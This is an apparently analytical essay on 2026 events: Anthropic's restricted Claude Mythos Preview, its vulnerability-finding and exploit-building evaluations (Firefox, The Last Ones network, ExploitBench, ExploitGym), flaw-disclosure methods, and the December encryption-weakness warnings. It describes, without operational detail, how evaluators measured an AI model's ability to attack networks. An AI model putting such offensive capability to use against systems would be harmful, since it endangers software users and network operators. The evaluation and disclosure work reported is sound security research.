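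Most of the flaws were still unrepaired, so describing them would have helped attackers. For many of these, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a written description of the flaw. The description can't be recovered from the code, but once Anthropic publishes it, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. The hashes make it hard to invent flaws afterwards, but until the descriptions appear, nobody can tell from them whether a flaw is serious, or even real.

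Outsiders also couldn't run the model unless Anthropic or one of its partners let them. Even some intended defenders had trouble getting access. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a file-transfer program installed on billions of devices. He accepted an offer of access and signed a contract, but he never received it. Someone else eventually ran the model on his code for him.

### Officials, bankers and sceptics

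Within days, the heads of America's biggest banks met the Federal Reserve chairman and the Treasury Secretary to discuss the model, according to an AFP report in The Star, *Mythos AI alarm bells*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described "an industrywide panic" in Fortune. David Sacks, who headed President Trump's council of advisers on technology, said the world had to take the threat seriously but that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics".

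The bankers' alarm is only weak evidence that Anthropic was right, because a cautious regulator would call a meeting even about a claim it thought had a one in ten chance of being true. Some of the bankers did know more than the public, since JPMorganChase was a partner.

Several security specialists accepted the threat but disliked how it was presented. Alex Stamos, of the start-up Corridor, mocked Anthropic's "marketing schtick" of introducing a supposedly terrifying product with cute cartoons. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspected hype but called the restraint admirable. He concluded that governments should oversee such releases because the public cannot tell a company's real concern from its advertising.

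Marcus is right that the restriction alone could not settle the matter. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, but it also gained a great deal of attention and closer ties with about 50 important organisations. A company without enough computing power to serve everyone might have made the same decision.

The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) sided with Anthropic on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. One could agree with him without believing every claim Anthropic made. Anthropic released a comparable model to the public nine weeks later. It guessed that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, or about $86 billion over nine weeks. If the delay cost Anthropic and its would-be customers $1 billion (an invented figure), the restriction was worthwhile under the cost-loss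 rule as long as it prevented a rise of more than 1.2% in cybercrime costs over those weeks.

In April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he wished he hadn't. He argued that an AI that can find serious flaws in every major system cannot necessarily combine enough of them to get in, and that iPhones, for example, are very hard to break into. He still thought that AI had become a huge cybersecurity problem that needed a major response.

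Some sceptics remained unconvinced. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

### The missing error rate

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist for AI at the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing security tools or said how often it raised false alarms. She argued that the company stopped experts from checking its claims by refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation, and presented the refusal as a public service.

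The false positive rate matters because a program could find every flaw by flagging every line of code, which would be useless. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, pointed out that similar models had caught nearly every real flaw but also reported plausible flaws in correct code. In April, Anthropic offered only a sample of 198 findings, and contractors had agreed with the model's severity rating on 89% of them. Tom's Hardware called the announcement a sales pitch based on those 198 reviews.

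Anthropic's May 2026 update on Project Glasswing partly answered the objection. By then, outside security firms had checked most of a sample of 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Of the 1,752 findings, 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws. The severity ratings were less accurate than the April sample had suggested, since reviewers rated only 1,094 of the real flaws (69%) as high or critical.

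Software maintainers may judge the same findings more harshly. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported that the model had listed five "confirmed" flaws in curl. After several hours' work, his team accepted one, which was of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Anthropic's reviewers count a flaw as real even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so they might have accepted some findings that Stenberg's team rejected.

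Stenberg also came close to making the comparison Khlaaf had asked for. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl. Mythos Preview found about 20 more bugs. He concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing", though he acknowledged that the earlier tools had had easier bugs to find and that curl was only one program. His result is good evidence that other models could find flaws too, but little evidence about exploiting them, which his team did not ask Mythos Preview to do.

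### Tests of the model's ability to attack

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's main concern in its own testing was that the model could build complete attacks out of the flaws it found.

Anthropic's first evidence came from a test using the Firefox browser, in which Mythos Preview greatly outperformed earlier models. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a successful attack on one part of the browser from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every success used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

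The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

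With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. More importantly, the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt who can try five times without consequence has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^5). If the first failure alerts the security staff, the chance may stay near 30%. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The institute could not say whether attacks on well-defended networks would succeed.

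Academic researchers published two harder tests in May. In both, the model is told about a known flaw and has to build an exploit for it:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Main difference from a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average steps completed, of 32 | 22 | 16 | No active defenders |
| ExploitBench: flaws that let the model run any code it liked, of 41 | 21 | 0 | The model starts from a known flaw |
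| ExploitGym: flaws successfully exploited, of 898 | 157 | 15 | The model starts from a known flaw, and some standard protections are off |

These results are less independent than the British ones. Anthropic supported the development of both tests and ran its own models on them, though the ExploitBench researchers verified the transcripts. But the gap between the two models is too large for Anthropic's involvement to explain.

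### How far ahead was it?

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit-building, into a single index and plotted models' scores by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five.

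Sceptics had noted that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests and that the public release of GPT-5.5 had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI explained that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The version that partners received was considerably stronger. The institute had first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a second British simulation, of a network that controls industrial equipment, but this version later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

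It is harder to say whether the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 large software organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought a great deal of money and effort to the search, and a larger search would find more flaws even without better tools. Epoch AI noted that the start-up AISLE had got some small, freely available models to recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in the first place.

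Firefox's security fixes offer a rough way to separate the two explanations. According to Wiblin, Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. That rose to about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they used an older Claude model and better software for directing it. In April they fixed 423, and Mythos Preview contributed to 271 of those fixes. Wiblin concluded that the model and the software around it both made a large difference. His estimate doesn't account for any extra computing time the developers may have used in April.

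Epoch AI judged that the model was better at finding flaws in practice mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and recognised which flaws mattered. It concluded overall that the model's abilities were more than hype. The assessment supports Anthropic's claim about exploits well but only partly supports its claim about discovery, which had been the main subject of public debate in April.

### From restriction to general release

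On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that redirected some requests.

Anthropic had said that a general release would come soon, so the safeguards may have been almost finished in May. But because the company had not published a standard for the safeguards in advance, outsiders could not easily tell whether they had improved enough or Anthropic had accepted more risk. A public target, such as the share of dangerous requests the safeguards had to block, would have helped.

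Anthropic also widened access for defenders. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reported in early June that the company was expanding the project beyond its first 50 or so partners. In October, Anthropic opened a three-level access programme through which security professionals can apply to use its strongest models with fewer restrictions.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed

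Repairing flaws turned out to be much slower than finding them. Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source software it has scanned. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, quoted the May figures for reports and patches, and the later ones come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026):

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
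| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get, some patches appear without an announcement, and maintainers had too much work. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. The 90 days have since passed for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 known patches were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these may be duplicates or flaws that the maintainers decided not to fix.

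In November, the security company VulnCheck gave a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which put the number of fixed flaws at 217. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated the figure in the trade press. Patrick Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explained the gap between 217 and 629. VulnCheck had counted only the flaws that Anthropic's ledger marked "fixed", whereas the 629 included every flaw for which a maintainer had released a patch. Cornelißen also noted that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, though his own site runs a rival scanning service. Neither figure includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft found in their own products, and those discoveries may be most of the project's benefit.

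VulnCheck also argued that the danger had been exaggerated, because attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This argument is weak because Anthropic was warning about what attackers could do if they had the model, and defenders had learned of these flaws first. Attackers would exploit few of the flaws if Glasswing worked as intended or if the flaws had never been worth attacking, so the low number cannot settle whether the danger was exaggerated.

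The criticism about maintainers' workload is stronger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases at their request. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that the company lacked the staff to check everything its models found. According to VulnCheck, curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to judge nine. Stenberg had already said that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, many from researchers using other AI tools, and his wife had begun to worry about his working hours.

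Anthropic paid for the model's use, but much of the remaining burden of the precaution fell on people like Stenberg, many of them volunteers. A public justification for Glasswing needed to address them as well as the customers who had to wait. The $4 million in donations was small compared with the work Glasswing created.

### Did the delay help?

One critic took the absence of visible disasters as a sign that people had exaggerated the model's abilities. Wiblin thought this was weak evidence, because safeguards might be working, most break-ins might go unnoticed, criminals might be slow to change their methods, or Mythos Preview might be far ahead of the models attackers could use.

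Anthropic had warned in April that such abilities would spread, and Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. If they were right, withholding the model could only give defenders a head start, and defenders lost much of it because repairs were slow.

Withholding one model also could not stop attackers from using others. Anthropic's restriction did not affect open models, which anyone can download, and vetting customers would achieve less if some of them resold their access. The delay may still have helped, because if Mythos Preview had been public in April, attackers might have had a much better tool while the flaws it could find were still unpatched. But they might also have ignored it and kept using cheaper tools.

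Researchers could learn more by counting successful attacks on organisations that used Mythos Preview and on similar ones that did not. But most early partners were large companies with excellent security teams, so they would probably have suffered fewer successful attacks even without the model.

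## Security flaws announced without details: the 2008 DNS bug and the 2026 encryption warning

Software maintainers who received a report from Project Glasswing could examine the flaw and decide whether it was real. But in July 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky asked the operators of much of the internet to act on a warning about a flaw that nobody would describe to them.

### Kaminsky and the DNS flaw

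Kaminsky had found a weakness in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as a bank's web address into the numbers computers use to find each other. An attacker could use the weakness to plant false translations, sending people who typed the right address to the wrong machine. The weakness was in the design of the system, so products from many companies shared it. If one company had repaired its software first, attackers could have studied the repair and then attacked everybody else.

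In March 2008, sixteen engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a joint fix. Microsoft, Cisco and other suppliers released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky said the flaw was serious and he would explain it at a conference on 6 August. He asked other experts not to speculate about it in public until then.

People who studied the patch could not easily tell which method Kaminsky had found, because the patch made answers harder to forge by almost any method. Each DNS query already carried a random number, with 65,536 possible values, that a genuine answer had to repeat. The patch made a second number random too, which raised the possible combinations to as many as 4 billion.

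Some experts suspected that Kaminsky had rediscovered an old problem and was advertising his talk. The programmer Daniel Bernstein had recommended the same repair years earlier. On 9 July Kaminsky explained the flaw privately to two of the sceptics, Thomas Ptacek of the security company Matasano and Dino Dai Zovi, and both then said publicly that he was right. Their support was more convincing than a friend's would have been because they had to admit that they had been wrong.

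The details stayed secret for 13 days. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher better known as Halvar Flake, published a guess about how the flaw worked. He argued that secrecy gave nobody extra time, since competent attackers could work the flaw out for themselves. Matasano then mistakenly posted an explanation it had prepared for the day the details became public, which confirmed Dullien's guess. The company soon took the post down, but others had already copied it, and working attack code was available within two days. Before the end of the month, attackers had used the flaw to send some users of an AT&T server in Texas to a fake Google page.

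Kaminsky's website had a test that told visitors whether their DNS server was vulnerable. In the first days 86% of the tested servers were vulnerable, and by 24 July 52% were. The share among all servers was likely higher, because people who visit such a page are probably more careful than average. Roughly half of operators had not installed the patch, but many had used the 13 days to do so, so Dullien was wrong that silence gave nobody more time.

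### Proving a flaw without publishing it

Kaminsky relied on vetting, in which a few trusted experts see the evidence and report their verdict. Vetting works for any kind of flaw, including one that only a long argument can establish. But everyone else must trust the experts, and each briefing makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that it stays secret is 72% with sixteen people and 36% with fifty. In Kaminsky's case, the confirmation came from the company of a man he had briefed to win over the doubters.

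A researcher can publish a hash, the kind of code Anthropic used to date its descriptions of unrepaired flaws, without confiding in anyone. The researcher should first add random text to the description so that nobody can test guesses against the hash. The hash is no evidence that the flaw is real until the description is published, and a dishonest researcher could publish hashes of ten claims and later reveal only the one that came true.

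Answering a public challenge is more convincing. Suppose someone claims to be able to break a type of digital signature, the code that proves a message came from the holder of a secret key. A sceptic creates a new key, keeps it secret and asks the claimant to sign a message as if they held it. If the signature is valid, the claim is true, unless the claimant stole the key. The best published method for breaking the most widely used elliptic curves would take about 2^128 steps, far more than all the world's computers could manage, so luck or brute force could not explain a valid signature.

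This works only for attacks that somebody can afford to carry out. If recovering one key took $50 million of computing time, few people would spend it to convince strangers. The sceptic must also choose the problem, because a claimant who chose it could have built it from a known answer. Even if the method stays secret, a correct answer shows rivals that the problem can be solved, which is one of the information hazards Bostrom describes.

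A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. In the standard illustration, Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour. Bob hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million (1/2^20). Bob is eventually convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

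To apply this to software, a researcher turns the claim into a calculation with a yes-or-no result, such as whether a certain input makes a certain program overwrite memory it should not touch. The researcher runs the calculation on the secret input and produces a proof that every step was correct, which anyone can check without seeing the input. The proof covers only what the calculation tests, so it cannot show that the flaw matters in practice, and it is worthless if the researcher has translated the claim badly. Anyone checking the proof must also know which program is flawed, so the researcher cannot keep that secret.

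In March 2026, Google's quantum computing group, Google Quantum AI, reported using such a proof. Its researchers had found that a quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources than previously estimated. They withheld the circuit (the sequence of operations the computer would perform) but published a proof that they had one of the stated size. The proof could not show when anyone could build a machine to run the circuit, because that depends on engineering.

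### Which claims are easy to check

The easiest claims to check are often the most dangerous to publish. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two results that Claude Mythos Preview found for about $100,000 each. One was a weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had deployed. Recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version should have taken about 2^64 steps, but the model's method took about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. The method runs from start to finish, so a sceptic can check the claim by watching it recover a key.

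The other result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling. Mythos Preview made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still need to get 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Nobody can run such an attack, so the reasoning has to be checked instead. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

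Neither result threatened a system in use, so Anthropic could publish both after consulting the government and other companies. It told HAWK's designers in June. In the same post, it wrote that researchers should consider what to do if a model found a weakness with an immediate real-world effect. Four months later, people were asking whether a model had found such a weakness.

### The week of 30 November 2026

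Most encryption on the web begins with RSA or elliptic curves. Each relies on a mathematical problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. NIST, the American standards agency, has approved replacements called post-quantum cryptography. The main ones rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions.

In late November, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had cracked the encryption behind online banking. Elon Musk helped spread them, according to *'This isn't over'* (Nolan, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes what happened next.

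On Monday 30 November Anthropic published papers describing theoretical attacks on the lattice problems behind the new standards. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explained that the attacks would need quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Anthropic had shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government beforehand, and it said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems. Many security specialists were annoyed anyway, because the rumours had led them to spend days worrying about something much worse.

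Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, told Nolan on Tuesday that his "hunch" was "this isn't over". He said that nothing the laboratories had announced would compromise modern encryption, but that if they found something that would, it would be too sensitive to publish straight away.

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American government systems, told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the notice, which cited "recent discoveries" that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The same day, the NSA issued a milder statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office. Eight companies, including Apple, Google,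 Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, then endorsed the government's guidance.

Cloudflare was also one of the eight. Its CEO, Matthew Prince, wrote on X: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Asked whether the NSA's warning meant that the newer, quantum-resistant algorithms had failed, he replied that there were "things worse than that", according to Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*. Prince later deleted this reply and wrote that "we're not doomed" and that there was still time. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, said he had walked back his first statement.

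Some headlines went further than Prince had. Tangermann's 2026 article was titled *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, although the NSA had not said that anyone had broken an algorithm. Musk wrote that "older protocols are no longer secure". Segal objected in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that the warnings had not said this.

On Thursday Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to prove who owns which coins, fell by nearly 12% to about $52,000, its lowest price since August 2024. The owners of four wallets untouched since Bitcoin's first year moved a total of about $10 million to more secure addresses. Cloudflare's shares rose by 15%. If a break would make Bitcoin worthless and nothing else had affected its price, a 12% fall would mean that traders thought a break was about 12 percentage points more likely than before. Some traders probably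 sold only because others were selling.

Late that day NIST posted a short statement saying it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, apparently the lattice work. It told organisations to speed up the switch and promised an earlier date for retiring the old algorithms. Soghoian (2026) pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST did not link to the statement from its home page.

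On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies named no algorithm, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. An American official told Caputo and colleagues that bank accounts were safe and "the world is not ending".

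### Working out the target from the advice

By then, specialists had already made a good guess at which algorithms were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code for the programming language Go, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) within hours of the NSA's notice. He concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. These include P-256 and Curve25519, two of the most common on the web.

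He worked from the NSA's instructions to operators. It told them to look for every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, and let them temporarily use P-384 or RSA where post-quantum methods were not ready. It left its post-quantum recommendations unchanged. If the NSA thought that RSA, larger curves and lattices were all still usable, the smaller curves were the obvious remaining candidate for the weakness.

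The NSA also allowed a widely available hybrid that includes Curve25519. It had previously discouraged hybrids, which combine an older method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker must break both. Valsorda took the change as a sign that the NSA was in a hurry. He also inferred that ordinary computers could exploit the weakness, because a new quantum attack would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no such advance.

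Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thought Valsorda's analysis was the best he had seen. In the SMBlog post *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), he added that the continued approval of RSA suggested AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem RSA probably depends on.

However, the list may simply have been copied from existing rules, in which case it would have been much the same wherever the new weakness lay. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that none of the listed algorithms currently had approval for use in national security systems, and that the NSA's guidance did not call them broken. Suppose a reader initially thinks it 50% likely that the smaller curves are the target. If the NSA would give this advice 90% of the time when they are and 50% of the time when they are not, the advice raises the probability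 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%. The change of policy on hybrids is better evidence of urgency than of the target, since it would help no matter which older algorithm was weak.

Other reports made Valsorda's conclusion more likely. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken once someone finds an attack faster than its designers said was possible, even if the attack is still too slow to use. The laboratories' statement of 5 December was also consistent with Valsorda's reading, since it said the post-quantum standards were not affected. But it did not say the same about RSA, and Prince, who had been briefed, had told people to assume that RSA was affected. He may have known something that the NSA's advice did not reflect, or he may simply have been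 cautious.

The 2008 patch protected people without revealing the flaw because it defended against a family of attacks. The NSA could have tried something similar by recommending only the switch to post-quantum cryptography, but operators who could not switch yet would have had no guidance on what to use in the meantime. By giving them that guidance, the NSA probably also told attackers where to look. Valsorda's post then made the hint easier to understand, though any attacker able to exploit such a weakness could presumably have drawn the same conclusion from the advice.

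### Urgent, but not an immediate threat

Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. The official messages were just as mixed:

| Who | Date | How urgent | What was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, to operators of national security systems | 2 December | "Immediately accelerate" the switch | "Some cryptographic systems currently in use" |
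| NSA, CISA and the White House, to everyone | 2 December | No "immediate and widespread threat" | "Some cryptography currently in use" |
| Prince | 2 December | "Do not underestimate it" | Assume RSA and elliptic curves |
| NIST | 3 December | Speed up the switch | Named no algorithm |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | 3 December | "No immediate threat" | Algorithms in use, apart from the lattice standards |
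| Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December | Not an immediate threat | Named no algorithm, but ruled out the post-quantum standards |

The NSA's two statements can both be true. The agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the years it takes to replace the encryption, and z the years until an adversary can break it. The secret is in danger if

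x + y > z,

a rule usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca. Bellovin noted that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. If replacing the encryption takes five years, a method that arrives at any time in the next 80 years is a reason to start now. A shop that wants to protect its customers' orders for two years, and can switch in one, has a problem only if the method arrives within three.

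For digital signatures, x is zero because a forged signature is useful only while systems still accept the old algorithm. The danger is that y exceeds z. Replacing signatures had therefore seemed less urgent than replacing encryption. Valsorda now wanted to start replacing both, because a weakness that ordinary computers can exploit could make z very small.

He suggested that the two messages could also be reconciled if only a few wealthy organisations could afford to carry out the attack, which would make the threat immediate but not widespread. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gave a somewhat different account on 6 December, reporting that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If this is right, the laboratories could not yet have answered a full-sized public challenge.

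The agencies did not explain any of this when they published the two statements. Valsorda thought the milder one was for the general public, but everyone could read both. People who saw only the notice to operators had reason to be frightened, and people who saw both had to guess which one applied to them. A sentence about how long different kinds of information need to stay secret would have helped without revealing anything about the weakness.

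### Should people have believed it?

People who could not see the evidence could still consider who was vouching for it and what they stood to gain. The AI companies clearly stood to benefit from being thought capable of historic mathematics. Cloudflare offers post-quantum protection and its shares rose sharply, so Prince's posts were weak evidence of how serious the matter was.

The NSA's warning was better evidence, because an agency that intercepts communications loses a possible source of intelligence when it tells the world to stop using encryption it might soon be able to break. However, Soghoian writes that many cryptographers regard the NSA as a malicious actor, and people who distrust it may suspect another motive. The two laboratories are also commercial rivals, so each would have had reason to doubt the other's claim.

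Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the clearest endorsement. He called the discovery new and valid, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. But the NSA had briefed his agency, and unlike Ptacek, he had not been a public doubter. The public could not learn much from the silence of academic cryptographers either. Soghoian understood that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and would lose access to them if they spoke, so even a cryptographer who thought the danger was exaggerated might have kept quiet.

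The companies' actions were more convincing than their statements. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own older encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. These changes take engineers away from other work, which the companies would be unlikely to do for a claim they did not believe.

Most organisations needed little convincing, because they would have to switch eventually. An executive order of June 2026 already required federal agencies to finish by 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. The cost to use in the cost-loss rule is therefore only the extra cost of hurrying. If hurrying adds $2 million and a successful attack would cost $200 million, hurrying is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of an attack succeeding by more than one percentage point.

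Soghoian worried mainly that hurrying would cost more than this, because an upgrade on the scale of Y2K, made without the years of planning and testing, could bring down important systems. If haste carries a 5% chance of a $100 million failure, the expected cost rises from $2 million to $7 million and the threshold rises to 3.5 percentage points. An organisation can reduce that cost by upgrading its most exposed systems first, but those systems are harder to identify without knowing which algorithms are weak.

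### The arguments over secrecy

Soghoian accepted that the findings might be serious, but criticised how the government was handling them. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had said almost nothing useful, so the public had to rely on the NSA, rumours and blog posts. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the switch a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Without the facts, outsiders could not tell whether Joyce or Prince was closer to the truth.

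Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses for years and kept them secret to exploit them. He had no evidence that it had. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but he argued that it is biased towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If the NSA did know, the warning was a smaller sacrifice than it seemed, because the agency would have given up the secret only when others were about to find it.

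The argument for withholding details depends on how long the repair takes. Kaminsky needed to withhold them for a month, because the patch was ready when he announced the flaw. Replacing the world's encryption takes years, and if the laboratories published a working way to break it before then, everyone still using the old encryption would be exposed. Knodel (2026) argued in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Even Landymore, who called Prince's posts reckless, thought releasing too many details before people could protect themselves would be irresponsible.

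Secrecy is less useful if others can make the same discovery. Two companies had found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could. If four other groups each have a 10% chance of succeeding in the next six months, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. That is a strong reason to warn defenders quickly but a weak reason to publish the method, because there is still a 66% chance that secrecy would give defenders the full six months.

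VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The companies announced no pause. They replied that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited an article by Goldwasser, the co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But adversaries who could steal the results would not need to make the discoveries themselves, so the companies' argument depends on their security. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened protection of their strongest models, but outsiders could not check this.

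According to VandeHei, the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models without telling the public. He approved of the government and the companies cooperating, but found it unclear why officials kept this regulation hidden. People at least knew about the precaution in the case of the encryption warning, and could argue about the reasons for it.

Some of the confusion was avoidable without revealing the weakness. Officials could have said roughly how much computing power the attack would need, whether RSA was affected, and when they expected to publish more. Kaminsky had named a date, so doubters knew when they would be able to judge him, but the companies gave none on 5 December. The companies could also have published a hash of their findings, so that people could later confirm what the companies had known that day. But a challenge or a zero-knowledge proof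 would have required them to name the algorithm.

Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, linked the scare to a $200 billion fall in the value of cryptocurrencies and to a wider pattern of alarming AI announcements. It was too early to call the scare a false alarm. The lattice papers had disappointed people who expected a catastrophe, but Anthropic had said plainly that the papers had no practical effect. The private findings were separate, and two governments had vouched for them. Many readers probably did not distinguish the two because they had heard about both within three days.

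### What was unknown on 6 December

People outside the small group with access did not know which algorithms were affected, whether the two laboratories had found the same weakness, or whether anyone had broken a full-sized key. If the attack was close to practical, operators had to replace vulnerable signatures within months. If breaking each key took a billion dollars' worth of computing, only the most valuable secrets were in danger, and most organisations could keep to an orderly plan.

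It was also unclear whether any laboratory had paused its research, and whether the NSA or a foreign intelligence service had found the weaknesses earlier. Publishing the method would show whether the mathematics was correct, but not whether an intelligence service had found the weaknesses first, because a service that had been using them to read other people's messages would have a strong reason to stay silent.

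## Extinction warnings from AI companies in autumn 2026

In September 2026, people at AI companies warned that AI might kill everyone. Nobody can wait for proof of that before taking precautions, because the proof would be the deaths themselves. The encryption warning that came from the same companies in December was different, because people who doubted it could expect to see the mathematics eventually.

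On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years, most of them at OpenAI and the rest at Anthropic, working on the stage of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

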